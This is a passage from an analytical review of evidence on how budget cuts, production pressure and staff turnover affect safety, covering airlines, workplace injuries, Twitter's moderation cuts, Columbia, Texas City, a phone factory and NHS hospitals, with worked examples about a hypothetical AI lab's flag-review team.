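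The incident data may be incomplete, however. Airlines reported almost no incidents on international flights, only 1 to 5 per cent of what Rose's model would predict for similar domestic flights, and she suspects that many went unreported. If struggling airlines reported a smaller share of their incidents than other airlines did, the true effect of low profits at small and medium airlines would be larger than the table shows.

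### When the whole industry is short of money

The link does not appear in data for the industry as a whole. Rose compared the US airline industry's average margin with its accident rate from 1956 to 1984 and found no sign that accident rates were higher in years with lower margins. The estimate had the opposite sign but was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is a weak test, since it has fewer than 30 yearly observations and an average can hide trouble at a few small airlines. The accident rate was also falling by about 6 per cent a year as technology improved, and it kept falling after deregulation.

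Stamolampros also studied the industry as a whole, but used monthly data from 1990 to 2014 and looked at economic conditions instead of profits. Accidents and serious incidents became more frequent after rises in fuel prices, short-term interest rates and stock market volatility. A 10 per cent rise in fuel prices preceded an increase of 8 to 9 per cent, or almost one more accident or incident every two months. Bad management at an airline can't cause any of these changes, so this design avoids one of the main problems with studying profits. The fuel result is less convincing than the other two because it appears only with a delay of exactly three months, while they hold with other delays too.

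Stamolampros then asked whether economic pressure works through managers' decisions or through stress on employees. He used the number of workplace safety violations found per inspection as a sign of managers' decisions, and airline employees' online reviews of their employers as a sign of stress. Only the violations predicted accidents, so he concludes that managers' decisions are the more likely cause.

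That conclusion is stronger than the data justify. The reviews cover only 80 months, compared with 286 for the violations, so an effect of stress would have been much harder to detect. The method also assumes that fuel prices and interest rates affect accidents only through what the violations measure. But an airline that reduces its fuel reserves may have more accidents without breaking any workplace safety rule.

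### Does maintenance spending help?

Rose's 1987 study found that airlines that spent more on maintenance had more accidents, perhaps partly because international airlines spent more on maintenance and also flew more dangerous routes. We would expect the opposite if tight budgets cause accidents by reducing maintenance.

Later studies found the expected link between higher spending and better safety. *The Effect of Line Maintenance Activity on Airline Safety Quality* (Rhoades, Reynolds and colleagues, 2005) linked higher spending at major US airlines to more line maintenance, the routine work done between flights, and to better overall safety. *Financial performance and safety in the aviation industry* (Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues, 2020) found that, among 110 airlines from 26 countries, those that spent more on maintenance and overhaul had lower accident rates.

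Fardnia and colleagues also found that profitable airlines had fewer accidents. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* (Khadivar, Murphy and Walker, 2024) reports the same pattern among 372 airlines in 70 countries between 1990 and 2016. These studies show that the pattern isn't limited to the United States, but they are weaker evidence that money causes it. Fardnia and colleagues found better safety in countries with strong law enforcement, strict regulation and healthy economies, all of which could also help airlines make money. Khadivar and colleagues found fewer accidents at airlines with well-qualified directors and stable leadership, and a capable board may well produce both the profits and the safety record.

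### Close to the profit target

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) studied 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007, a period with 915 accidents. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*, he found that accident risk was highest at airlines very close to their financial targets, not at the poorest airlines. For every 10 per cent that an airline's results deviated from its target, in either direction, an accident became 7 per cent less likely. The same pattern appeared in 5,829 less serious incidents.

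*BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (The Daily Universe, 2012) reports that Madsen started from the behavioural theory of the firm, in which managers judge their results against a target, often based on recent performance, and change their behaviour according to how far they are from it. An airline just short of its target can reach it by postponing a little maintenance, while one far above has no need to and one far below would still miss it. Madsen doubts that managers do this consciously, but points out that people take risks to reach a goal without realising it.

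Another reason airlines in serious financial trouble may become more careful is that an accident could put them out of business. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* describes a study that fits this explanation, in which managers became more risk-averse when profits fell below what they had hoped for. Closer attention from inspectors could have the same effect.

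Earlier studies mostly fitted a straight line to the data, and Madsen thinks this is why they contradicted one another. The table applies his figure of 7 per cent repeatedly, starting from a risk of 100 for an airline exactly on target.

| Profit compared with target | −30% | −20% | −10% | On target | +10% | +20% | +30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident risk | 80 | 86 | 93 | 100 | 93 | 86 | 80 |

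A researcher who studied only airlines that met or beat their targets would see just the right half of the table, and a straight line fitted to that data would suggest that profits make airlines safer. If the airlines had all missed their targets, the line would suggest that profits make them more dangerous. If the sample were spread evenly across the table, the line would be flat, and the researcher would conclude that profits don't matter.

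The studies also measure different things. Rose used the profit margin itself, while Madsen used the distance from a target that moves with the airline's recent results. An airline that makes almost no profit year after year has a low margin and is close to its target, so both studies would predict that it is dangerous. Their predictions differ for an airline whose profits suddenly collapse. Rose's comparison of each airline with its own average implies that its risk goes up, while Madsen's model implies that it goes down. Rose's data end in 1986 and cover large airlines, and Madsen's begin in 1990 and cover almost four times as many airlines, so each result may be right for its own period. Accidents are too rare for either study to be conclusive.

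### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

The link between budget pressure and failure rates is easier to measure for workplace injuries because they are common. Cohn and Wardlaw compared injuries at 25,380 US workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the finances of their 2,251 parent companies. About 4 per cent of workers in the sample suffered a recorded injury each year.

When a company's debt rose by 22 per cent of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6 per cent more injuries the following year, and 6.5 per cent more injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a day. These figures come from comparing each workplace with itself over time. Debt in the previous two years predicted injuries, but debt in later years did not. If injuries had been driving companies into debt, they should have been linked to later debt instead.

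Cash gave a less consistent result. Companies with more of it had fewer injuries, but the difference vanished once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself. They therefore looked for events that suddenly changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety, and found three:

- In 2004, a new US law let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35 per cent, and they brought back $312 billion.
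- In 2007 and 2008, credit dried up, which hurt companies that had a lot of debt about to fall due.
- Between 2002 and 2008, the price of oil rose from about $25 to over $130 a barrel, which gave oil producers more money to spend at their workplaces outside the oil business.

The researchers matched affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and compared how their injury rates changed. Injury rates generally fell after a windfall and rose after money became tight, especially at companies with more debt. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduces a company's injury rate by 8 to 12 per cent. The oil test is weak because it covers only 150 workplaces at 19 companies. But the three events affected largely different companies, so a hidden cause would have had to produce the same pattern all three times by coincidence. This is stronger evidence than the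 airline studies provide that a shortage of money itself makes work more dangerous.

An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small and that it counted violations rather than injuries. A company can save money in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule that an inspector would check. Lenders can also add to the pressure when a company breaks the conditions of a loan, because they gain influence over how it operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) concludes that the cost-cutting they press for worsens safety for ordinary employees.

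More money doesn't help, however, if it comes with more pressure to produce. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied US metal mines as world prices rose and fell. A higher price gives a mine more money for safety, but it also makes every hour of lost production more expensive. Injuries and violations of safety rules rose substantially when prices went up, so the second effect was generally larger. When an event increased only a mine's cash flow, injuries fell. An organisation can therefore become more dangerous during a boom, even with a generous safety budget, because stopping work to fix something costs it more.

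### Companies that just meet their forecasts

Production pressure also builds towards the end of a reporting period. Stock market analysts forecast companies' earnings, and missing a forecast even slightly can embarrass a company's managers. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injuries at companies that met or just beat the forecasts with injuries at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably.

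According to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*, about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that just met their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies, a difference of about 12 per cent. After the researchers allowed for other differences, injury rates were still 5 to 15 per cent higher in periods when a company just met its forecast than in its other periods.

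The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which managers can reduce at short notice. Both can add a little to the current quarter's earnings. The link was stronger where unions were weaker and where a company's insurance premiums depended less on its injury claims. Managers seem to have taken more risk with safety when injuries cost the company less and fewer people could object.

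Caskey and Ozel, like Madsen, found the most danger among companies close to their target. Their result makes Madsen's more credible because it comes from different industries and uses forecasts made by outsiders. The effect they measured is probably smaller than the true one, because it includes some companies that met a forecast exactly through luck, without cutting anything.

*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, particularly where internal governance was weak. Managers of those companies were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Scrutiny from analysts can apparently protect workers, even while pressure to meet a particular forecast tempts managers to cut corners.

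### Safety cuts at Twitter

Technology companies seldom publish both the size of their safety staff and a measure of how well those staff perform. Twitter, now called X, had to disclose some of this information. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, it dismissed much of its workforce. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to ask about the effects and published the answers in January 2024.

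The company's trust and safety staff, who write and enforce its rules against abuse, had shrunk by about 30 per cent worldwide. The number of safety engineers had fallen by 80 per cent, from 279 to 55, and the number of moderators it employed directly had roughly halved. The company took 20 per cent longer than before to respond to users' reports of hateful posts, and 75 per cent longer to respond to reports about direct messages.

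These delays are surprisingly small. The review team in the previous section received 8.5 flags a day and could review 10. Losing 2.5 per cent of its capacity would make its average delay 20 per cent longer, and losing 6 per cent would make it 75 per cent longer. If it lost 30 per cent, it could no longer keep up. Twitter may have had a lot of spare capacity, or may have kept most of the people who handled reports. Users may have sent fewer reports, or reviewers may have spent less time on each one. The response times don't show which of these happened, and only the last necessarily means worse decisions.

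A longer response time can itself cause harm, because more people see a hateful post while it waits for review. But response time doesn't measure how often moderation fails. A company could respond to every report within a minute by rejecting them all unread, or respond quickly to the few reports it receives while most abuse goes unreported. A failure rate would need a measure of exposure, such as how often users see hateful posts per million posts viewed. Even that would not isolate the effect of the staff cuts, because Twitter also let many suspended accounts return at about the same time.

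The loss of the engineers is probably the hardest change to detect in these figures. Software that finds abusive posts keeps running after its builders leave, and response times may hardly change at first. The software becomes less effective as abusers learn to evade it and nobody updates it.

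## How safety capacity erodes over years

An abuse filter can keep running for months after the engineers who built it have left. Cuts to a safety team save money immediately, but the damage builds up slowly. Output may even rise at first, because the people who used to do maintenance can do other work.

### The capability trap

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) explain how this delay can trap an organisation. The two management researchers had carried out over a dozen case studies of companies' improvement efforts, in industries from semiconductors to oil. In their model, a team's output is the time it spends working multiplied by its capability, which is how much it gets done per hour. Capability grows when people spend time on prevention, such as maintenance, training and finding the causes of recurring faults. It declines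 on its own as machines wear out and procedures go out of date.

Suppose managers want more output but won't hire anyone. Employees first work longer hours, and when they can't add more, they take time from prevention. Output rises at first because capability hasn't declined yet. But faults accumulate, and repairs take up the time needed for prevention. Output falls, managers press for more, and employees cut prevention again. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the capability trap.

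Take a team that tests software and has 100 working hours a week. It spends 60 of them running tests, 20 repairing tools that have broken and 20 on maintenance that stops tools from breaking. Assume that 20 hours of maintenance exactly offset wear, and that the repair work grows when the team does less:

weekly change in repair hours = (20 − maintenance hours) ÷ 20

If the team halves its maintenance, its weekly repair work grows by half an hour every week, or by an hour if it stops maintenance altogether.

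| Time | Maintenance (hours) | Repairs (hours) | Testing (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Week 0, maintenance halved | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Week 20 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Week 40 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Week 40, maintenance stopped | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Week 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Week 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

The cut seems to work for the first 20 weeks, but by week 40 the team has done exactly as much testing in total as it would have done without the cut. Stopping maintenance then seems to work too, because it brings testing back to 60 hours, but this gain disappears in 10 weeks instead of 20.

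To get out of the trap, the team could spend 30 hours a week on maintenance from week 60. Its weekly repair time would then fall by half an hour each week, returning to its original level after 80 weeks, but at first only 10 hours a week would be left for testing. A manager who has to show results this quarter is unlikely to choose this.

Managers may not realise they are in the trap, because they can't see where the extra output came from. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who demands more effort and gets six more productive hours a week from each employee. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and less time on the web, and the other four are taken from prevention. The manager thinks the pressure produced six hours of extra effort, three times the real figure. When output falls months later, the manager concludes that the staff have become lazy again. Employees make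 this mistake more likely by hiding their shortcuts. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone overstated their progress and hid known defects.

The best test of the theory comes from the chemical company Du Pont, which found in 1991 that it spent 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry leaders, yet its plants' uptime was 10 to 15 per cent lower. It also had the most maintenance employees relative to the value of its plants, and they still worked more overtime. Judged by headcount alone, its maintenance would have looked unusually well resourced. Repenning and Sterman trace the problem to cost cuts that began after the 1973 oil crisis. A broken pump has to be fixed, so the cuts fell on preventive work, and mechanics then spent more and more of their time on breakdowns.

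Du Pont used a simulation game to teach its employees about the trap, and some plants moved mechanics back to planned maintenance. At those plants, the average time between pump failures rose by 12 per cent each time cumulative operating experience doubled, compared with 5 per cent at 23 similar plants without the programme. After three doublings, the gains are 40 per cent and 16 per cent. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent at the plants with the programme and rose by 7 per cent at the others. The comparison with similar plants makes this much better evidence than a single success story, though the plants that took part may simply have had more capable managers.

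### Drift towards the limit of safe operation

An organisation can become more dangerous without anyone ordering a cut. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes an organisation's daily work as moving within three limits, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, its staff can't cope with the workload, or its operation becomes unsafe. Managers push for lower costs and employees look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move the work towards the safety limit. This happens because people constantly vary how they do their jobs and tend to keep the variations that save money or effort.

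Multiple safeguards make this drift harder to notice. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in a hundred. Once a week, the plant has a fault that would cause an accident if all three failed. It should have an accident about once in 19,000 years. If a crew stops maintaining one safeguard and it no longer works, the interval falls to about 190 years, and nobody at the plant is likely to see any difference. If a different crew then neglects another, the interval falls to about two years. Each crew may know only about its own shortcut, and neither shortcut looked dangerous alone.

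Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987. At different times, people in different departments and companies had added equipment, allowed excess loads and passenger numbers, transferred the ship to a different port and pushed to save time. Each was trying to be efficient, and none could see the combined effect on the ship. He argues that preventing the final mistake would only have delayed the accident, since some other ordinary variation would have triggered it. Safety campaigns can counter the drift, but only while they last. He would rather show people where the limit is and let them practise working near it.

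Rasmussen's account is useful but hard to test, because he gives no way to measure how far an organisation is from the limit. He also drew it partly from records of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. The simulation study *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift, so the theory is consistent, but a simulation can't show that real organisations behave this way. The drift is not inevitable, since US airlines' accident rate kept falling after deregulation despite stronger competition.

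### Collapse under small interruptions

Slow erosion can end in a sudden failure. In 1977 two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The crew that took off without clearance had been dealing with a diversion from another airport, a limit on their working hours, a narrow runway, drifting cloud and garbled radio messages. Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, used this accident and others to build a mathematical model of how small interruptions, each familiar and manageable, can overwhelm people when there are many of them.

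In the model, interruptions that people haven't dealt with pile up and cause stress:

stress = (interruptions pending ÷ time available to clear them) ÷ normal rate of clearing them

If a crew normally clears 10 interruptions a minute and has one minute available, 10 pending interruptions produce a stress of 1, and 30 produce a stress of 3. Moderate stress makes the crew work faster, which reduces the backlog. Beyond a certain point, stress makes them slower and more prone to errors, so the backlog grows and causes more stress.

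The researchers simulated one-minute surges in interruptions. When interruptions arrived at double the normal rate, the crew worked faster and recovered. When they arrived at 2.2 times the normal rate, the crew kept falling further behind even after the rate returned to normal. In the queue of flags described earlier, by contrast, reviewers work at a constant speed and eventually clear any temporary surge.

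The size of surge the crew can survive depends on its spare capacity. As capacity falls or the normal workload rises, it takes a smaller surge to overwhelm the crew, until the slightest one is enough. Luck also matters. In simulations with the least variable workload, some organisations collapsed after 78 minutes and others lasted 15,000. An organisation can therefore lose its spare capacity over several years without symptoms, then fail in an ordinary bad week. A long period without accidents is weak evidence that it still has enough people.

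The exact figures mean little outside the model, because Rudolph and Repenning didn't fit them to a real organisation. The model also depends on the idea that performance rises and then falls with stress, which psychologists dispute. Rudolph and Repenning defend this idea only for urgent situations that last minutes or a few hours. People who can stop the interruptions, for example by halting operations, may avoid the collapse.

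### The loss of Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and damaged its heat shield. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) starts with NASA's finances after the Cold War. The agency had lost its strongest argument for more money but kept its ambitious plans, including an expensive space station. From 1994 the White House budget office insisted that any cost overruns on the station come out of the human space flight budget, where the only other large programme was the shuttle.

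The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that the shuttle's budget lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power over about a decade, compared with 13 per cent for NASA as a whole. NASA postponed safety upgrades and improvements to its facilities while the ageing shuttles needed more maintenance. The board also gives the size of the programme's workforce and the number of missions it flew each year.

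| | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| Total workforce | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |
| Missions in the financial year | 7 | 4 | −43% |
| Workforce per mission | 4,299 | 4,366 | +2% |

The number of missions fell as fast as the workforce, so the cuts didn't necessarily leave each person with more work. But staffing per mission varied greatly from year to year, and in 1997 the programme flew eight missions with about 2,400 people for each. Some work, such as keeping the launch facilities running, also had to be done however often the shuttle flew. NASA's own staff shrank the most, which left fewer people to oversee the contractors.

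The cuts looked harmless for years before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003. Daniel Goldin, then the head of NASA, dismissed warnings in 1994 that the cuts would affect safety. In September 2001 another senior official testified that NASA had reduced the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five.

The board found intense pressure to keep to the schedule. Only the shuttle could carry the station's remaining American, European and Japanese modules, so every delayed launch also delayed the station. Managers were working towards a fixed delivery date for one module, Node 2, a requirement the board called artificial. The board concluded that the schedule pressure that had preceded the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 had returned.

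NASA's safety staff also remained weak between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. After Challenger, a presidential commission called NASA's safety system "silent" and recommended an independent safety office with enough people and direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority. Each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director, and NASA later handed some safety oversight to contractors. According to the journalist Warwick, the Columbia investigators recommended an independent safety programme and an independent engineering authority with control over technical requirements and waivers. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation board, said that the shuttle programme "should not be deciding its own margins".

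The board made a stronger causal claim about management than about money. In a synopsis published by the news site Spaceflight Now, it called management practices "as much a cause of the accident as the foam", but said only that the accident was probably related "in some degree" to NASA's budgets. That distinction is reasonable because investigators can reconstruct how managers handled concerns about Columbia during its flight, but can't identify which of the 12,629 lost jobs, if any, would have made a difference.

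The shuttle was also dangerous before most of the cuts. In 1989 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if 98 per cent of flights succeeded, NASA would have an even chance of losing a shuttle within 34 flights. At that success rate, NASA would have had only a 17 per cent chance of flying 87 missions without losing a shuttle, as it did between the return to flight after Challenger and the loss of Columbia. The cuts may have made an accident more likely, but a fully funded programme could easily have lost a shuttle too.

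### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a processing unit when a distillation tower overfilled. Pressure relief devices opened and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Its vapour ignited, and the explosions killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused losses of over $1.5 billion.

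The clearest cause of the deaths was the location of the work trailers, which had little to do with the size of the workforce. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident* (2005) reported that everyone who died was in or near the trailers, some only 121 feet (37 metres) from the release. If BP had put the trailers elsewhere, the same explosion would probably have killed far fewer people, however many operators were on duty.

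The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) also looked well beyond the tower, blaming "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels" of BP in a final report approved 5–0. At the press conference, the board said the company had a "broken safety culture" (Dittrick, 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). It is harder to connect a particular budget cut to the explosion, because that requires showing what the refinery would have bought with the money and that this would have prevented the accident.

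The board listed human factors among its key issues, meaning the effects of training, fatigue and equipment design on people's work. It is easier to show that these conditions existed than that they caused an accident. Work records can show that an operator was tired, which makes mistakes more likely, but not that a rested operator would have noticed the tower filling up.

### The cuts that nobody investigates

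The Texas City investigators interviewed 370 people and reviewed over 30,000 documents, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation of the March 23, 2005, Explosion and Fire* (2007). Nobody does this at refineries that made similar cuts and didn't explode, but investigators would probably find postponed repairs and tired operators there too. Rasmussen similarly argues that workers routinely depart from written procedures to get their jobs done, so after an accident investigators can nearly always find someone who broke a rule.

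This selection bias can make cuts look dangerous even if they have no effect. Suppose 90 out of 100 refineries cut their safety budgets, and every refinery has a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident whether it made cuts or not. On average there will be 10 accidents, 9 of them at refineries that made cuts. If cuts instead double the risk, there will be 19 accidents on average, 18 of them at refineries that made cuts. Someone who reads only the accident reports will find cuts in 90 per cent of them in the first case and 95 per cent in the second, and could hardly tell the two cases apart without also counting the refineries that had no accident.

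The space shuttle programme flew 60 missions in the financial years 1993 to 2002 without losing a shuttle, while its workforce was shrinking. That doesn't show that the cuts were safe, because even if each mission had a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the programme would have had a 30 per cent chance of completing all 60.

Other research describes some serious losses of capacity that don't appear in accident reports. BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, cut costs during the 1980s, and Repenning and Sterman report that this led to more breakdowns, higher maintenance costs and less planned maintenance. By the early 1990s the refinery was well behind others in the US, and BP considered selling or closing it.

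Lima adopted Du Pont's maintenance programme in 1994. Its maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months, as the theory predicts for an organisation escaping the trap. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents fell by three quarters. These figures come from conference papers about the programme and a personal communication, and no other refinery was used for comparison. Some of the improvement may have come before Lima adopted the programme, since the count of pump failures starts in 1991.

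Accident investigations can still establish things that statistics rarely do. One well-documented case can show that a mechanism is possible, for example that a safety office without authority can fail to stop a dangerous practice. Investigators can find out which safeguards failed, in what order, and what managers knew when they made their decisions. They can also examine earlier warnings in the same organisation that didn't end in disaster. Before the Columbia disaster, foam had struck shuttles without destroying one, and NASA had come to treat those strikes as an acceptable risk.

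## Turnover, inexperience and rapid growth

A team can become less capable while its headcount stays the same if newcomers replace experienced people. The shuttle programme's workforce figures, for example, give the number of people who worked on it in 2002, but not how many of them had been there when NASA lost Challenger. Working that out would also require data on turnover (the share of staff who leave in a given period) and tenure (how long each person has worked there).

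### What a departure costs

Suppose an experienced member of an AI lab's flag-review team resigns, and the lab replaces her the next day. The lab still loses knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which alarming flag usually comes from a harmless software fault. She knew which engineer to call about a strange log entry, and he trusted her enough to interrupt his work. She may also be the only reviewer who remembers an incident three years ago that began with an ordinary-looking flag. The lab probably has a report on it, but her replacement won't know to look for it.

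Software projects lose knowledge in much the same way. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, Rigby, Zhu and colleagues (2016) point out that developers who leave take with them the knowledge of what they decided and why. They also cite earlier research that found that people who take over abandoned code are less productive and more likely to make mistakes.

The replacement makes more mistakes at first and takes up his colleagues' time. Suppose a team receives 8.5 flags a day and has five reviewers who can each handle 2, for a total of 10. If a newcomer replaces one of them, handles 1 flag a day, and reduces his colleagues' combined output by half a flag a day with his questions, the team's capacity falls to 8.5. It then has no spare capacity, and a backlog will tend to build up until he improves, even though the team is fully staffed. Some of the harm from turnover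 is therefore the same overload that a shortage of staff causes. The rest comes from inexperience and would remain even if the team had plenty of time.

### Paydays at an electronics factory

*The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* (Moon, Loyalka and colleagues, 2020) provides unusually detailed evidence of how turnover affects reliability. It covers a factory in China whose 44 assembly lines produced 45.7 million units of a premium mobile device between September 2014 and June 2015. The researchers traced each device to the line and week that produced it, then checked whether it had needed a repair or replacement by July 2019. This gave them a failure rate for each line's weekly output, covering at least four years of use. They compared that rate with the share of the line's workers who had quit that week.

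An average line had about 300 workers and lost 5.1 per cent of them a week, so in 20 weeks as many people quit as the line employed. The factory replaced them quickly, so the headcount stayed fairly steady.

Workers who had decided to quit usually waited until they had been paid. In the week before the monthly payday week, 2.9 per cent of workers quit, compared with 9.3 per cent in the week after it. Devices made in the weeks after payday were 10.2 per cent more likely to fail than devices made in the weeks before.

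A badly run line might both lose more workers and make worse devices, but it doesn't change the date of payday. Moon and colleagues therefore used payday as an instrumental variable, which means they used only the part of turnover that payday explains. They also controlled for workload, the backlog of orders and the factory's gradual improvement over time. They found that each extra percentage point of weekly turnover increased failures by 0.74 to 0.79 per cent.

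If weekly turnover rises from 5 to 10 per cent, this estimate implies about 4 per cent more failures. For example, if 500 out of every 10,000 devices failed at the lower turnover rate, about 520 would fail at the higher rate. That is a small difference for any one customer, but the 2022 version of *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* puts the associated costs at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The factory's own tests missed the problem. Workers placed each device in a machine that passed or failed it, so the testers' experience made no difference, and no device moved to the next stage without passing. But a device can pass with its battery slightly out of place, or with soldering that will give way after a year of being dropped. The company monitored quality closely, but the link with turnover still surprised it.

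The payday method has a weakness, because payday may affect quality in other ways. Perhaps the workers who stay are tired or distracted that week. Moon and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the weeks after payday, including comparisons between lines in the same week. These lines used the same supply of components, so a bad batch couldn't explain the difference. Each percentage point of turnover was still associated with more failures, but the increase was only 0.21 to 0.44 per cent. On these figures, going from 5 to 10 per cent turnover would mean 1 to 2 per cent more failures instead of 4.

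The two estimates may differ because the larger one includes some effect of payday itself, or because losing many workers at once does more harm per worker than losing a few. The smaller estimate makes it less likely that turnover matters only because the most capable workers leave after payday.

Workload mattered less than turnover at this factory. Raising each worker's output by 50 per cent increased the failure rate by only 0.4 to 0.9 per cent, and ten more hours of overtime increased it by 1.3 to 1.6 per cent. The factory had designed its tasks to be simple and standardised, so workers could probably speed up without becoming much less careful. Turnover still raised the failure rate, even though simple tasks should have made newcomers easy to train and managers, who knew when each payday was coming, could move experienced workers to the most critical stations. In a job that takes a year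 to learn, each departure would probably do more damage, but far fewer people would leave each week.

### Turnover in English hospitals

*Nurse and doctor turnover and patient outcomes in NHS acute trusts* compares staff turnover in one month with deaths among patients admitted in the next, at 148 English hospital trusts over nine years, from 2010 to 2019. It controls for the number of nurses and senior doctors at each trust, because hospitals with high turnover may also be short of staff, which could by itself explain any extra deaths.

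On average, 2.35 per cent of a trust's nurses left each month, either for another trust or for a job outside the health service's hospitals. When nurse turnover was one standard deviation higher, or about 20 more nurses leaving, there were 35 more deaths per 100,000 admissions. A similar increase among senior doctors, about seven more leaving, was associated with 14 more deaths per 100,000 admissions. Each departure in either group was thus associated with roughly two more deaths per 100,000 admissions. An average trust admits about 4,600 patients a month, so losing 20 more nurses would mean one or two more deaths.

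About 2,690 of every 100,000 patients died within 30 days of admission, so 35 more deaths is an increase of 1.3 per cent. The paper gives 8.89 per cent because it mistakenly divides 239, the number of extra deaths a month across all the trusts, by the death rate per 100 admissions.

The study compares different months of the same year at the same trust and adjusts for the season, so problems that last all year can't produce the link, but a crisis that lasts a few months, such as a disease outbreak, could. BMJ Group's *Efforts to reduce staff turnover may improve patient care and hospital quality* accordingly warns that the study doesn't allow firm conclusions about cause.

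The link appeared only for emergency patients. Among patients with planned admissions, turnover had no significant association with deaths or emergency readmissions. Fewer than one in 200 planned patients died, compared with one in 24 emergency patients, so an effect on deaths would be harder to detect in the planned group.

The link between nurse turnover and deaths was almost twice as strong when the researchers averaged turnover over the previous nine months, which suggests that the harm from departures builds up. With a twelve-month average, the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant. Hospitals may recover within a year as newcomers learn the job. But a twelve-month average also hardly changes from month to month, so the researchers had little variation to compare.

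The same limitation probably explains why the number of nurses had no significant effect in this study, since a trust's headcount changes little within a year. The result is therefore not good evidence against the studies that link low nurse staffing to deaths.

### Learning curves

How much damage inexperience does depends on how fast people learn. For many repeated tasks, the error rate falls by about the same proportion each time a person's experience doubles:

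error rate after n tasks = error rate on the first task × n^(−b)

The exponent b measures how fast the person learns. Each doubling of experience multiplies the error rate by 2^(−b), so if b is 0.32, the error rate falls by 20 per cent each time.

Suppose a new reviewer handles five flags a day and, after 100 flags, wrongly dismisses 10 per cent of the dangerous ones. The table shows what happens if b is 0.32.

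| Flags reviewed | Time in the job | Dangerous flags missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 weeks | 10% |
| 200 | 8 weeks | 8% |
| 400 | 16 weeks | 6.4% |
| 800 | 32 weeks | 5.1% |
| 1,600 | 64 weeks | 4.1% |

The reviewer's miss rate falls by 2 percentage points in the second month, but takes another 32 weeks to fall from 5.1 to 4.1 per cent. A team of ten people who have each reviewed 1,600 flags misses 4.1 per cent. If one of them leaves and the replacement has reviewed only 100, the team misses 4.7 per cent, a rise of 14 per cent. If five are replaced at once by people with equally little experience, it misses about 7 per cent. These figures assume that everyone reviews alone and that the remaining members are as careful as before. Having a second reviewer check the newcomers' decisions would reduce the damage, but would take up that reviewer's time.

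Organisations have learning curves too. Under Du Pont's maintenance programme, for example, the failure rate of its pumps fell by about 11 per cent with each doubling of operating experience.

An organisation can keep learning while its staff come and go. At the electronics factory, the failure rate fell by 0.7 to 0.8 per cent a week, or about a quarter over 40 weeks, as the company learned how to assemble the device. It did this while losing 5 per cent of its workers a week. Much of what it learned must therefore have been stored in its procedures, equipment and components, or in the people who stayed. An extra percentage point of turnover in a given week cancelled roughly one week of this progress for the devices made that week.

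This suggests that teams can partly offset turnover by building what experienced people know into procedures and automatic tests. Doing so works best for repeated tasks and helps little with judgements that differ every time.

### Teams that have worked together

Learning curves are usually based on how much work a person or team has done. Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009), in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, argue that this approach assumes stable teams, which are rare. They instead measured team familiarity, the average number of times that each member of a team has worked with each of the others.

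Replacing one person reduces familiarity by more than the person's share of the team. If four people have all worked together on two previous projects, their familiarity is 2. Replacing one of them with a stranger means that three of the team's six pairs have never worked together, so familiarity falls by half, to 1, although only a quarter of the team has changed. In a similar team of ten, replacing one person removes a fifth of the familiarity, and replacing three removes more than half.

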